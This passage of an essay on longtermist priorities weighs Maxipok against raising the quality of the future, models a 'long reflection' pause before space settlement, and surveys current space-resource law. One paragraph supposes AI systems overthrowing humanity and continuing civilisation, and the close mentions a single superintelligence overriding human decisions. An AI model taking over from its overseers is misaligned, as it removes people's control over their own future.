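Dividing space among groups could produce any value between the two clusters, even if the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest. If a group that makes valorium controls 37% of the galaxies, the future is worth about 37% of the maximum. If some groups never converge, the total depends on how much they hold, so convergence among the others does not restore the two clusters. A single group could also produce an intermediate value if each member spent part of her share on doing good and the rest on herself.

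MacAskill and Assadi think that slightly increasing the share of the stars held by those with better moral views when settlement begins could add lasting value, if the initial division persists. This would not count as reducing existential risk, because the change is not drastic.

To compare it with survival, suppose that:

- humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to settle space;
- groups with good values would hold 30% of the resources and use them as well as possible;
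- everyone else's use would be worth nothing.

On a scale where the best future scores 100, a surviving future is worth 30. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising the share of the good groups from 30% to 31% adds one point to the value of a surviving future, or 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points in expectation. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points. A one-percentage-point increase in the good groups' share therefore adds about 2.7 times as much expected value as the same increase in the chance of survival.

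The ratio depends heavily on what the other groups would do with their 70%:

| Value of the other groups' use, compared with the best use | Gain from one point of share | Gain from one point of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A quarter as good | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Half as good | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 90% as good | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Half as bad as the best use is good | 1.20 | −0.05 |

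The two gains are equal when the other groups' use is a third as good as the best use. Above that level survival matters more, because most possible settlers would do something worthwhile. In the last row the other groups do so much harm that survival has slightly negative value. One reader doubted that settlers would create suffering on such a scale, since people who preferred death could end their own lives. But someone might still create suffering as a threat, and the argument doesn't cover beings whose owners deny them that choice.

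If ordinary uses of resources are worth less than a thousandth of the best uses, the first row of the table applies, and the share of resources held by those with good values is very important. The claim that the best uses are so much better would therefore support Maxipok in a united civilisation, but it counts against Maxipok in a divided one.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares survival and quality without assuming a division. He puts the chance of survival this century above 80%, and expects a surviving future to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would gain as much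 as removing all the risk.

These numbers depend on Dichotomy being false. If a surviving future could be expected to achieve 90% of the value of the best one, removing all risk would gain 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. Following the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill also argues that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways. Saving it would then be worth less than the value of the average surviving future suggests.

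All these calculations compare changes of the same size, but one change may take much more effort than the other. One percentage point of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies is 200 million galaxies, and nobody has shown how to reliably move even one galaxy from bad uses to good. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view and claims only that improving the future is "in the same ballpark" as survival. In the simple case above, survival would again be the better goal if raising the share of resources used well by one point took three times as much work as raising the chance of survival by one point.

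### What defenders of Maxipok reply

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in comments on the EA Forum that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it cannot be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with the alternatives. Bostrom called it "at best" a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi refute a much stronger principle, that almost everyone acting for the impartial good should follow Maxipok almost everywhere. He has also argued against that principle.

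He also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most things people could lock in that would lead away from the best futures would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, so they would themselves count as existential catastrophes. He accepts exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not.

If he is right, reducing existential risk already includes much of the work that MacAskill and Assadi recommend. Someone following Maxipok would have to care how people divide the stars, because a bad division could be a catastrophe. The disagreement is then partly about which losses count as catastrophes. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers are neither fully clear nor consistent about this. A fall in the good groups' share from 30% to 2% would presumably be drastic, and a fall from 30%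 to 29% would not. Yet in the simple case, the fall to 29% matters more than a one-point fall in the chance of survival, and a rule that counts only catastrophes ignores it.

Cotton-Barratt's complaint about practical advice is harder to answer. The world-government example shows that there can be better actions than the one Maxipok favours, but not that people who look for them will do better on average than people who concentrate on survival.

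Another reader argued that extreme division would bring Dichotomy back. If space had a vast number of owners, good and bad uses would average out, so nearly all surviving futures would be worth about the same. Suppose that 10,000 groups each independently have a 30% chance of holding good values. The share held by good groups will then almost always be between 29% and 31%. That share is predictable, but it can still be changed. Converting one group would add only a hundredth of a percentage point, while an allocation rule that raised every group's chance to 40% would raise the share to about 40% in nearly all futures. The reader's argument therefore counts against working on groups one at a time, but not against influencing the rules.

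Some people might defend Maxipok by denying that anything except extinction has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule of maximising the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. AI systems that overthrew humanity might continue that civilisation, so the rule would give little reason to prevent a takeover. MacAskill and Assadi also judge lasting lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, though they do not calculate this.

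A further political reply is that rival governments, such as those of the United States, China and Russia, might agree not to do things that would end the world. They are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it, or even on how to decide. So a rule that many people can follow together may do more good than a more accurate one that divides them.

### Telling which shift is an improvement

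The simple case also assumes that people can tell which groups have good values. Suppose someone works to raise the share of values she favours, and does as much harm if she is wrong as good if she is right. If her probability of being right is q, the expected gain from one point of share falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × (2q − 1), which is zero when q is 50%. The gain exceeds the 0.3 from a point of survival only if q is above about 69%.

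MacAskill writes that people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like, and he warns against committing to one vision. This uncertainty makes it risky to promote a particular set of values, though people may still be able to recognise some bad ones, such as a desire to cause suffering.

Promoting values can also waste effort when others promote different ones. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* that few people work on spreading values, and that values seem easier to change than the chance of extinction. He later withdrew the essay's advice where it encouraged competition between people who would all gain by cooperating. Paul Christiano's reply, *Against moral advocacy*, had persuaded him that compromise was more valuable than he had realised. If two movements spend equal sums pulling the future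 in opposite directions, their efforts may cancel out, whereas both would gain if they spent the money on preventing extinction. Tomasik still defended offering people arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they care about.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* proposed instead measuring the share of future resources that people use as a comprehensive process of reflection recommends. People could raise that share without knowing in advance which values are best, but they would need a process that reliably finds those values and enough powerful people willing to follow its conclusions.

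## Postponing settlement in order to deliberate

The best-known proposal for such a process is the long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity would work out what is worth doing with the stars before acting. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made it the middle stage of his plan for humanity. People would first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then reflect, and only then start to achieve their potential.

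### What would stop and what would go on

Suggestions for how long the reflection should last vary widely. Ord guesses centuries or more. In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill mentions both ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and a period of a million years. He compares the reflection to the time someone should spend thinking before choosing a career. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a ten-billion-year civilisation as 42 minutes is of an eighty-year life.

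The pause would apply to irreversible steps. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each such step, including redesigning human biology and spreading to other galaxies, but they would not have to finish moral philosophy first. Life and progress in most fields would continue. Ord compares the pause to the Renaissance, which also went on for centuries across many fields.

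MacAskill wants people to commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as a better understanding of the world, more empathy and more free time. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would do the judging, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. His book *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted in the critical essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, adds that people could move fairly freely between varied societies, which would give some evidence of which are better to live in. International rules might also stop any country from becoming populous enough to conquer the rest.

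The main argument for postponing settlement is that even a million-year delay would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. A participant in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argued that the proposal follows from Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed. If wiser people would later see a superintelligence built around the values of 2025 as a catastrophe, then avoiding that mistake is worth waiting millennia, just as avoiding extinction is.

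History gives some reason to expect such mistakes. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 blog essay, suggests that settlers a few centuries ago might have taken slavery to the stars, settlers sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and settlers today might take factory farming. *The most important thing we'll ever do* concludes that nobody should trust whoever reaches space first to build a good society there.

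### When waiting pays

Waiting to deliberate pays if the expected improvement in how people use the resources is larger than everything the wait puts at risk. For small losses the condition is

g > T/5.5 billion + r × T + q × L

- g is the relative gain in the value of a surviving future. If deliberation raises that value from 10% to 11% of the best possible, g is 10%.
- T is the length of the pause in years, and T/5.5 billion is the share of galaxies lost in that time.
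- r is the background risk per year.
- q is the chance that somebody breaks the pause and settles first.
- L is the share of the future's value that such a first mover would destroy, compared with a pause that runs its course.

A 100-year pause would lose about 2 parts in 100 million of the future's expected value as galaxies recede out of reach. A background risk of 0.01% a year would lose about 1% over the same period, which is half a million times as much. If nobody defects, deliberation has to make the future just over 1% better to justify the pause. A 20% chance that somebody defects and destroys half the value would add about 10 percentage points to the expected loss. Whether the pause is worthwhile therefore depends almost entirely on background risk and defection.

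The table shows the gain from deliberation needed for this 100-year pause to break even. Its figures come from multiplying the chances of avoiding each loss instead of adding the losses, which makes a difference when the losses are large.

| Chance that someone moves first | They destroy 10% of the value | They destroy 50% | They destroy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
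| 20% | 3.1% | 12% | 23% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 35% | 84% |

Whether these gains are realistic depends on how good the future would be without a pause. If it would achieve 10% of the best feasible value, the upper end of what MacAskill expects, deliberation would only have to raise that to 13.5% to justify a pause despite a 50% chance of a defector who destroys half the value. If it would achieve 90% anyway, deliberation could increase its value by at most 11%, so even a 20% chance of such a defector would rule out a pause.

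The people who break a pause are likely to be those who care least about deliberating, so they may use the stars worse than a typical first settler would have. This is a reason to expect L to be high.

A background danger doesn't count against waiting if it would also have struck settlers during the same century. But another participant in the thread pointed out that if most dangers are local, staying in one solar system could make them worse.

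A much longer pause is acceptable only if humanity becomes very safe first. At a constant risk of 0.01% a year, a 10,000-year pause carries a 63% chance of catastrophe, and the survivors' future would have to be 2.7 times as good to make up for it. Ord's plan puts safety first for this reason. *What is existential security*, a summary of that part of his book, repeats his example of a risk that starts at 1% a century, the same level as in the worked case, and then falls by a tenth of its value every century. Humanity then has a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. With risk falling this way, a 10,000-year pause carries about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, and a million-year pause hardly any more, because nearly all the risk comes in the first few thousand years.

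### Bans, expiring commitments and waiting probes

A pause could take several forms, and they differ most in how easily someone can break them.

| Design | Who enforces it | How a defector gains | What it fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on settlement or acquisition | Governments, by inspecting launches and stopping them if necessary | Reaches unclaimed stars or solar power first | Which governments can lift the ban |
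| Commitment that expires unless renewed | The same governments, one term at a time | Prepares during the term and blocks renewal | The date of the next decision and who votes on it |
| Probes that claim a place and await instructions | Software on each probe | Takes over the transmitter, or launches probes with orders of its own | Who may send the instructions, and who holds each galaxy until they arrive |

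In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes restrictions of varying strength, from norms and non-binding agreements to outright bans on owning certain space resources. A restriction could be designed to take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. He also proposes a clause for new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks advocates of this clause might meet little resistance, because hardly anyone now expects to need the freedom it would take away.

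People would be much more tempted to break a ban on taking resources within the solar system than a ban on leaving it. A participant in the Hanson thread thought it impossible to hold back technologies that people want for selfish or near-term reasons, but possible to hold back those that are very expensive and offer no obvious benefit to individuals. Settling distant galaxies fits the second description, since the settlers could send little or nothing home. Solar power in space fits the first, since it could make one country stronger than all the others within years.

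Building collectors is also easier to monitor than launching probes. MacAskill argues that industrial growth takes time and happens where others can see it, so governments could respond to each other's moves instead of relying entirely on a single act of trust. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching probes from a finished swarm of collectors would take hours, leaving rivals no time to respond. A ban on interstellar launches would therefore become much harder to enforce once anyone had built a swarm, unless the ban also covered the launchers.

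Giving commitments an expiry date would guard against a temporary ban becoming permanent. MacAskill suggests that new laws and institutions should lapse unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years or, if thinking has sped up, after AI systems have done a set amount of computation. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force after another four. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project.

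MacAskill thinks temporary commitments suit questions that people are not yet wise enough to answer, such as how to use space resources. But a century-long pause made up of 20-year terms would have to be renewed four times. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the pause has a 66% chance of lasting the full century. Countries that want to settle could openly build ships during the ban without breaking it, then vote against the next renewal. Other countries would know this and might start building too.

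Probes that wait for instructions would let a civilization claim galaxies before deciding how to use them. The fleet would leave now, land, and build radio receivers, which MacAskill suggested as a way to receive later inventions. The probes would do nothing more until they also received conclusions about values.

A signal sent to Andromeda would arrive 25,000 years before a probe launched at the same time at 99% of light speed, so people could launch the probe first and decide on its instructions later. Deliberating for 10,000 years would therefore cause no delay at distances of more than about a million light years, because the instructions would still arrive before the probe. Even for the farthest galaxies that a fleet at this speed could reach, a signal could leave Earth about 165 million years after the fleet and still get there. Probes sent to stars inside the Milky Way would have to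 wait for most of the 10,000 years, during which the stars would burn about a millionth of their fuel.

The first term of the condition would then almost disappear, and anyone who set out later would find the galaxies taken. But launching the fleet would itself claim the galaxies, and to its rivals, a group that says it is only reserving them for humanity looks exactly like a group that is seizing them. Every power would therefore have reason to launch its own waiting fleet first. Only a joint fleet would avoid this, and its owners would have to agree in advance who could send it a valid instruction.

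People who launch probes before they finish deliberating would also have to choose what the probes do if no instructions ever arrive from Earth. If the probes stay idle, a catastrophe on Earth leaves every claimed galaxy unused. If they follow a best guess programmed at launch, much less is lost in a catastrophe, and the term for background risk shrinks. But whoever wrote that guess would have answered the question that the deliberation was meant to leave open, and anyone who preferred their answer would gain by silencing the transmitter.

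### The authority that holds the pause

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small choices in the same direction add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo (cities built around cars would be an example). Preventing all such change for centuries, he argues, would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, enough to deserve the name "world government". People would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the pause might last forever.

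In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a 2020 essay that Hanson quotes, Stocker adds that the stages come in the wrong order. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but creating either would be the kind of decision that the reflection is supposed to examine. He thinks people might also enhance their minds to reflect better, and so change human nature before deciding whether they should. According to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*, critics can conclude from this that it makes no sense to treat safety and keeping moral options open as successive stages, because each has to be traded against the other throughout.

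Hanson accepts that people might temporarily slow change in a few limited areas before especially important decisions. Most of his objection does not apply to a ban on sending probes to other stars, because nobody sends them yet, but it does apply to Ord's wider version, which also covers human biology. One participant in the thread doubted that any government could fund Alzheimer's research while banning for millennia anything that extends life beyond 120 years.

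Some defenders reply that the reflection could permit many changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another participant answered that, with enough money and coordination, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. Interstellar launches come close, though, because the senders can recall a probe that has left at 99% of light speed only if it carries a receiver and responds to commands.

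Even a narrow ban needs an enforcer who can stop a launch anywhere in the solar system. Ord would rather have "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" than a single government, but more constraints are needed as technology improves. A treaty and some inspectors may be enough if only two countries can build the launchers, but the enforcer has to watch everyone if any small group with self-copying machines can build one.

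An authority with that much power might use it to stay in place, and it would have a century to prepare to extend its rule. Its members would not have to be corrupt. A pause on acquiring space resources preserves the existing ranking of countries, so those at the top would sincerely find reasons to extend it. Dividing control among several countries makes a takeover by one of them less likely, but does little to prevent an extension that would benefit them all. Ord suggests commitments that are very difficult but possible to overturn, like the provisions of a constitution. This would allow people to end the pause, but it also brings back Hanson's worry about vetoes.

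If a pause might never end, the condition for waiting needs a term for that risk. A 1% chance of an endless pause reduces the future's expected value by nearly 1%, as much as a century of background risk does in the worked example. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview about his book, Ord said that a civilisation that follows a bad path for millions of years, but could turn back at any time, has not suffered an existential catastrophe. He would call this a failure to achieve its potential. On the aggregative view, the loss from unused galaxies is the same whichever term is used.

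The rule for ending the pause therefore matters as much as the pause itself. If nearly everyone must agree to end it, a minority can prolong it indefinitely, and if nearly everyone must agree to renew it, a minority can start the race. A simple majority rule avoids both problems, but the result then depends on who has a vote, and digital people or the citizens of fast-growing countries could change the majority. Whichever rule is adopted first would probably last. MacAskill points out that almost no major institution has adopted the better voting methods that researchers have known for decades, because changing the method would change who holds power.

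### Whether deliberation would help

Stocker doubts that there is one best way to organise society, and concludes that a search for it could go on for ever without succeeding. He cites the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who held that real goods can be incompatible. Classical and Christian ideals have been in contact for two thousand years, and no state has realised the classical ideals without violating the Christian ones. Athens offered its citizens political participation and Sparta gave them discipline, but no city could have had both in full.

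In the interview, Ord accepted that some disagreement may be intractable, especially if ethics comes down to what people like. The aim would then be the best achievable compromise. Space makes compromise easier than it was for Greek cities, because incompatible societies can have separate galaxies. MacAskill similarly imagined that part of civilisation might pursue art and ordinary flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss. He also considered the short cut of dividing the universe equally among ten billion living people and letting them trade. He estimated each share at perhaps a thousand galaxies, but it would be two on Ord's count of reachable galaxies. He expected a fairly good result, but noted that if some moral view is correct, many owners might miss it.

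Giving opposing groups separate galaxies would not settle every dispute. Someone who thinks that torture is wrong wherever it happens cannot accept a compromise that gives torturers a galaxy of their own. Defenders of survival say that wise descendants could decide against settling space if suffering-focused views turned out to be right. The suffering-focused philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, replies that careful and compassionate people would avoid most of the terrible outcomes anyway. The worst futures are those in which such people lose control, so nobody uses the option not to settle. A period of reflection is therefore worth least to people with suffering-focused views unless they can also make sure that it happens.

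*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a pause could make people worse at thinking. In war, trade and engineering, people suffer for misunderstanding the world. Without that pressure, the ideas that spread would be those that are fun to believe or that stigmatise doubters. The essay warns that if the economy stopped growing, people could gain only at each other's expense and would use moral arguments as weapons. The author knows of no great advance that Japan made during its centuries of seclusion. The essay concludes that reflection should go on alongside growth and settlement.

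A settlement ban need not stop growth, however, as the essay partly concedes. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about 300 years to match the sunlight reaching Earth and about 1,000 years to match the Sun's whole output. A 100-year ban on leaving the solar system, or even on using its resources, would therefore limit growth only if it were much faster. If energy use doubled every six months, for example, it would reach the Sun's output in 22 years.

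The argument about evidence is harder to answer. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* also argued that each step of reasoning may contain an error, and that people have to check long chains of thought against the world, in ethics as elsewhere. People could run some experiments near home by founding new kinds of society in the solar system and observing how they turn out, and a failed one would not have spread to a million stars. But they could not learn this way how a society fares after a million years on its own.

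People alive during the pause also have reasons of their own to end it. Stocker notes that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, nearly all of which would sacrifice for descendants they would never meet. He argues that this would unravel the pause, because the more likely someone is to break it, the less others gain by keeping it. Each expected defection therefore makes the next more likely.

### A shorter pause

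*For A Deep Reflection* proposes reducing these problems by reflecting faster, once AI systems can do most intellectual work. They might then make more progress in a few years than people could make in a thousand. If the chance of a defector who destroys half the value is 20% over a century, spread evenly, a three-year pause needs a gain of only about 0.4% to break even, compared with 12% for a century-long pause. The advantage of the shorter pause would be much smaller if those three years were unusually dangerous. A risk of 1% a year would by itself reduce the expected value by 3%.

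Stocker anticipated this reply in 2020. By an estimate he cites, a planet-sized computer could repeat all the thinking humans have ever done in about a millionth of a second. He objected that building a machine fit to settle moral questions might itself be the long reflection, since its makers would have to decide what counts as a good answer. *The Long (Self-)Correction* partly supports him, since it lists people's over-optimism about partial solutions to AI safety among the flaws that seem hard to fix even with help from AI.

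Recent work examines how much people must agree on before settlement begins. *Why Viatopia is Important* uses MacAskill's term "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. On this approach, people would have to secure the conditions for choosing well before the pause ended, but would not have to choose a final destination. They could then take each irreversible step once they were confident in it. The companion essay, *Viatopia and Buy-In*, says the main obstacle is persuading governments, AI developers and the public that reflection is the right way to decide, and looks for compromises that would give each of them something.

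MacAskill himself expects that the world will probably not choose to delay. He thinks leaders may realise that large-scale settlement is coming only a few years before it happens, which would leave very little time to design a pause and negotiate its terms. He therefore wants experts in space law to start discussing large-scale uses of space now, so that governments have proposals to work from when they begin to negotiate.

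## What space law now says about claiming resources

Negotiators would not be starting from nothing. The Outer Space Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* in outer space, took effect in October 1967, before anyone had walked on the Moon. It has 118 parties, according to the entry *Outer Space Treaty* on Kris Yotam's wiki, among them the United States, Russia, China and India. These articles bear on claims:

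- Article I leaves every country free to explore and use space and to reach all areas of celestial bodies.
- Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
- Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.
- Article IX requires countries to pay due regard to each other's interests and to consult before doing anything likely to interfere harmfully with others.

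A country therefore cannot annex a crater on the Moon. A January 2026 editorial in the Taipei Times called the treaty vague about private claims and saw this as a loophole. The loophole is small for land, because a company's title to a crater is worth little unless a government enforces it, and a government that did so would arguably be appropriating the crater by "any other means". It is much less clear who owns ice or metal that a company has already removed.

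### Who owns what a miner takes away

The treaty has no rule on extracted material. Supporters of mining compare space to the high seas, where no country owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. They also point to the rocks that American and Soviet missions brought home, which both governments kept. Space Renaissance International, a pro-business group and United Nations observer, argues in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) that miners could own resources once they are extracted, because the later Moon Agreement limits its ban on ownership to "natural resources in place".

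Opponents reply that removing a deposit is a "use" that Article II covers, and that a government cannot grant its companies a title it could not hold itself. A 2019 working paper submitted to the United Nations argued that national space laws exist mainly to keep a country's activities within the treaty, so the rules for exploiting resources must come from international law.

Neither side's case is conclusive. The comparison with the high seas fails on the most important point because lunar ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself. The Apollo missions are a limited precedent because they brought back only 382 kilograms of rock and soil, for research. The argument from wording relies on an agreement that most countries never joined. But the opponents' reading of "use" seems too broad, because Article I expressly allows countries to use space, and some uses, such as melting ice for drinking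 water, consume the resource.

The dispute matters because extraction can achieve nearly everything that owning the land would. Suppose three companies remove all ten million tonnes of the ice that machines can reach in a crater over 30 years. On the supporters' reading, nobody has appropriated anything, because latecomers may still enter the crater, even though no reachable ice is left.

### The Moon Agreement

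Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" (United Nations 2002). The parties agree to set up an international regime for mining once it is "about to become feasible". One aim of the regime is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that contributed to exploring the Moon, but the Agreement has no formula for the shares. In the meantime, missions may take scientific samples and use local minerals to support themselves.

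Few countries have joined the Moon Agreement. The status page for the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* listed 17 parties in January 2025, none of which has launched a person into space on its own rocket. India signed in 1982 but never ratified. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. It gave no reason for leaving. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* notes that no country had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties, and that Saudi Arabia had signed the rival Artemis Accords less than six months before giving notice.

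### National laws and the Artemis Accords

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens and companies that commercially recover a space resource to own, transport, use and sell it, subject to the country's international obligations. In the same act, Congress disclaimed sovereignty over any celestial body.

Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the Emirati law as covering any company with its headquarters or a subsidiary in the country. The profile also raises the possibility that countries will compete to offer the loosest rules, as some already do when registering ships.

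The American act gives a company rights to the resources it has obtained, but not to a deposit still in the ground. After a company spends years finding ice, a rival could therefore land beside it and start digging, and the company's best protection would be to dig faster. Landowners above a shared oil field used to face the same incentive and drilled far too many wells. The incentive also resembles Hanson's race for the stars on a small scale.

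NASA and the US State Department launched the Artemis Accords in 2020 as non-binding principles for civil activity on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. Each country signs them with the United States. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes the central clause, in which signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have signed while remaining parties to the Moon Agreement. Oman became the 61st signatory on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Portugal became the 60th, according to *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026). China and Russia have not signed. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) notes that countries without a space programme may also sign.

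Under the Accords, a country can announce a safety zone, an area around its operations where it asks others to coordinate before they approach. The zone should be no larger than the work requires and should end when the work does. Signatories also promise to respect free access, so a zone is not meant to keep others out. But if the best ice lies in a crater five kilometres across, a zone with a radius of two kilometres could cover about 64% of the crater, and it could last for decades because a mine may operate that long.

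The first tests of the law will probably come near the Moon's south pole, where some peaks get almost constant sunlight and shaded craters hold ice. NASA's Artemis II and China's Chang'e 7 were both due to launch in 2026, and Wikipedia's *Artemis Accords* gives 2028 as the American target for returning people to the Moon. The *Taipei Times* editorial says NASA wants a nuclear reactor on the Moon within five years, while China and Russia plan one by 2035. A reactor's owner would have a sound safety reason to keep others at a distance.

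China and Russia argue that their planned lunar station complies with UN rules because a group of countries, rather than a single state, would control it. That defence is weak if it means several governments may jointly hold what none of them may hold alone.

### The United Nations draft

A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to write principles that both camps could accept. Under the plan in the UN space office's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the committee would agree on the principles by consensus in 2027, and the General Assembly might then adopt them as recommendations.

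The group's chair and vice-chair divided their text according to how much agreement it had. The first part of Freeland and Ahmed (2025), in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, covers matters on which members broadly agree, and it repeats the wording of Article II almost exactly. The second part has clauses without such agreement, including these:

- Extraction does not inherently amount to national appropriation, the same wording as in the Accords.
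- Countries may set up temporary safety zones.
- Countries should avoid depleting the resources of an area or destroying a celestial body.
- Later versions may add rules for sharing benefits and an international mechanism for licensing.

Space Renaissance International reports that in September 2025 the group provisionally moved wording on extraction into its main text, which suggests that the American position is gaining support. Benefit-sharing has been harder to agree on. Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) describes disputes over its structure, over licensing and over the role of private companies.

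According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*, Freeland told the committee's legal subcommittee in April 2026 that a consolidated draft would go to members by early September. Up to six more meetings would follow, the first on 24 September. The parent committee also scheduled three consultations on lunar activities for June, according to UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026).

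### Four things a settler might want

| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement | US act and Artemis Accords | UN draft of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lunar ice** | No country may own the crater. Ownership of extracted ice is in dispute | Nobody may own ice in place. Parties owe each other a mining regime that does not exist | The miner owns what it extracts and can have a safety zone around it | Ownership and safety zones both lack agreement |
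| **An asteroid** | No country may annex it. There is no rule on using it up | Same rules as for lunar ice | The miner owns what it extracts, possibly until nothing is left | A clause against destroying it lacks agreement |
| **A large solar collector** | The owner keeps the machine, and no country may appropriate its orbit. Sunlight is not mentioned | No specific rule on sunlight | Neither has a specific rule on sunlight | Bracketed wording would exclude orbits and solar energy |
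| **Another star system** | No country may annex any of it | Does not apply outside the solar system | The act has no distance limit, but the Accords do not cover planets of other stars | Covers all of outer space, but only as advice |

The right to extract could let a company mine a small asteroid completely, taking the whole celestial body without ever claiming it. The clause against destroying celestial bodies would forbid this. A less disputed clause, under which countries should restore mined areas as far as practicable, probably would too, because an asteroid that has been completely mined can't be restored. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to turn Mercury into solar collectors would violate both clauses.

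The gap for solar energy is more serious. Lawyers had noticed it by 1978, when *SPS International Agreements*, a Space Studies Institute study of solar power satellites, found that a draft of the Moon Agreement proposed no rules for solar energy. The UN group may now leave solar energy out on purpose. In the earlier example of two countries building collectors, a four-year head start gave the leader about 94% of the Sun's output, and no legal text clearly forbids that. Rivals could argue that so many collectors appropriate their orbits "by means of use or occupation", but a single satellite also uses an orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty sets no threshold at which use becomes appropriation.

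Governments have already quarrelled over orbits. When Colombia joined the Outer Space Treaty in March 2024, it declared that part of the geostationary orbit belongs to Colombia. (The Dutch database lists this declaration under the Moon Agreement, apparently by mistake, since the Secure World Foundation (2025) cites a notice showing that Colombia ratified the Outer Space Treaty.) France objected to Colombia's interpretation in January 2025, according to a list kept by the UK government. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, which gives the country below an obvious argument for claiming that part of the orbit. The argument doesn't apply to orbits around the Sun, which don't stay above any country.

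The law on claiming other star systems is clear but hard to enforce. Article II has no distance limit, so no country may annex a planet 10 light years away. But if the home government asked its settlers for an explanation, the answer would take at least 20 years to arrive. Settlers who declared independence would no longer belong to a country bound by the treaty. MacAskill would like interstellar launches to require other countries' consent, but none of these texts requires it. A company needs approval only from its own government.

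### Whether early rules would last

80,000 Hours argues for working on these rules now. The United States Constitution has survived while the population grew more than a hundredfold, and an early agreement on space might similarly guide settlements as they grow. If self-copying probes spread quickly, the rules sent with them could be almost impossible to change. Countries might also find it easier to agree about remote stars than about the Moon. Any one country is less likely than humanity to survive until settlement, so its government has less to lose by being generous about distant galaxies. That advantage would shrink if leaders came to expect settlement within their own careers.

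The history of Article II supports part of this case. Its wording has lasted almost 60 years, and even governments that want mining rights say those rights are consistent with it. But its practical meaning has changed quickly. In 2015 the United States passed a law granting rights in extracted resources, and a little over a decade later more than 60 governments have endorsed the idea behind it. The Moon Agreement has had little effect because the countries able to reach the Moon have stayed out of it.

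80,000 Hours also sets out the opposing argument, that later decisions could "wash out" early ones. The longer settlement takes, the more chances governments have to replace today's rules. Advanced AI will probably arrive before anyone can settle space widely, and it could also overturn early decisions by transforming politics and technology within a few years. Some longtermists expect a single superintelligence to make all earlier work on space law irrelevant.

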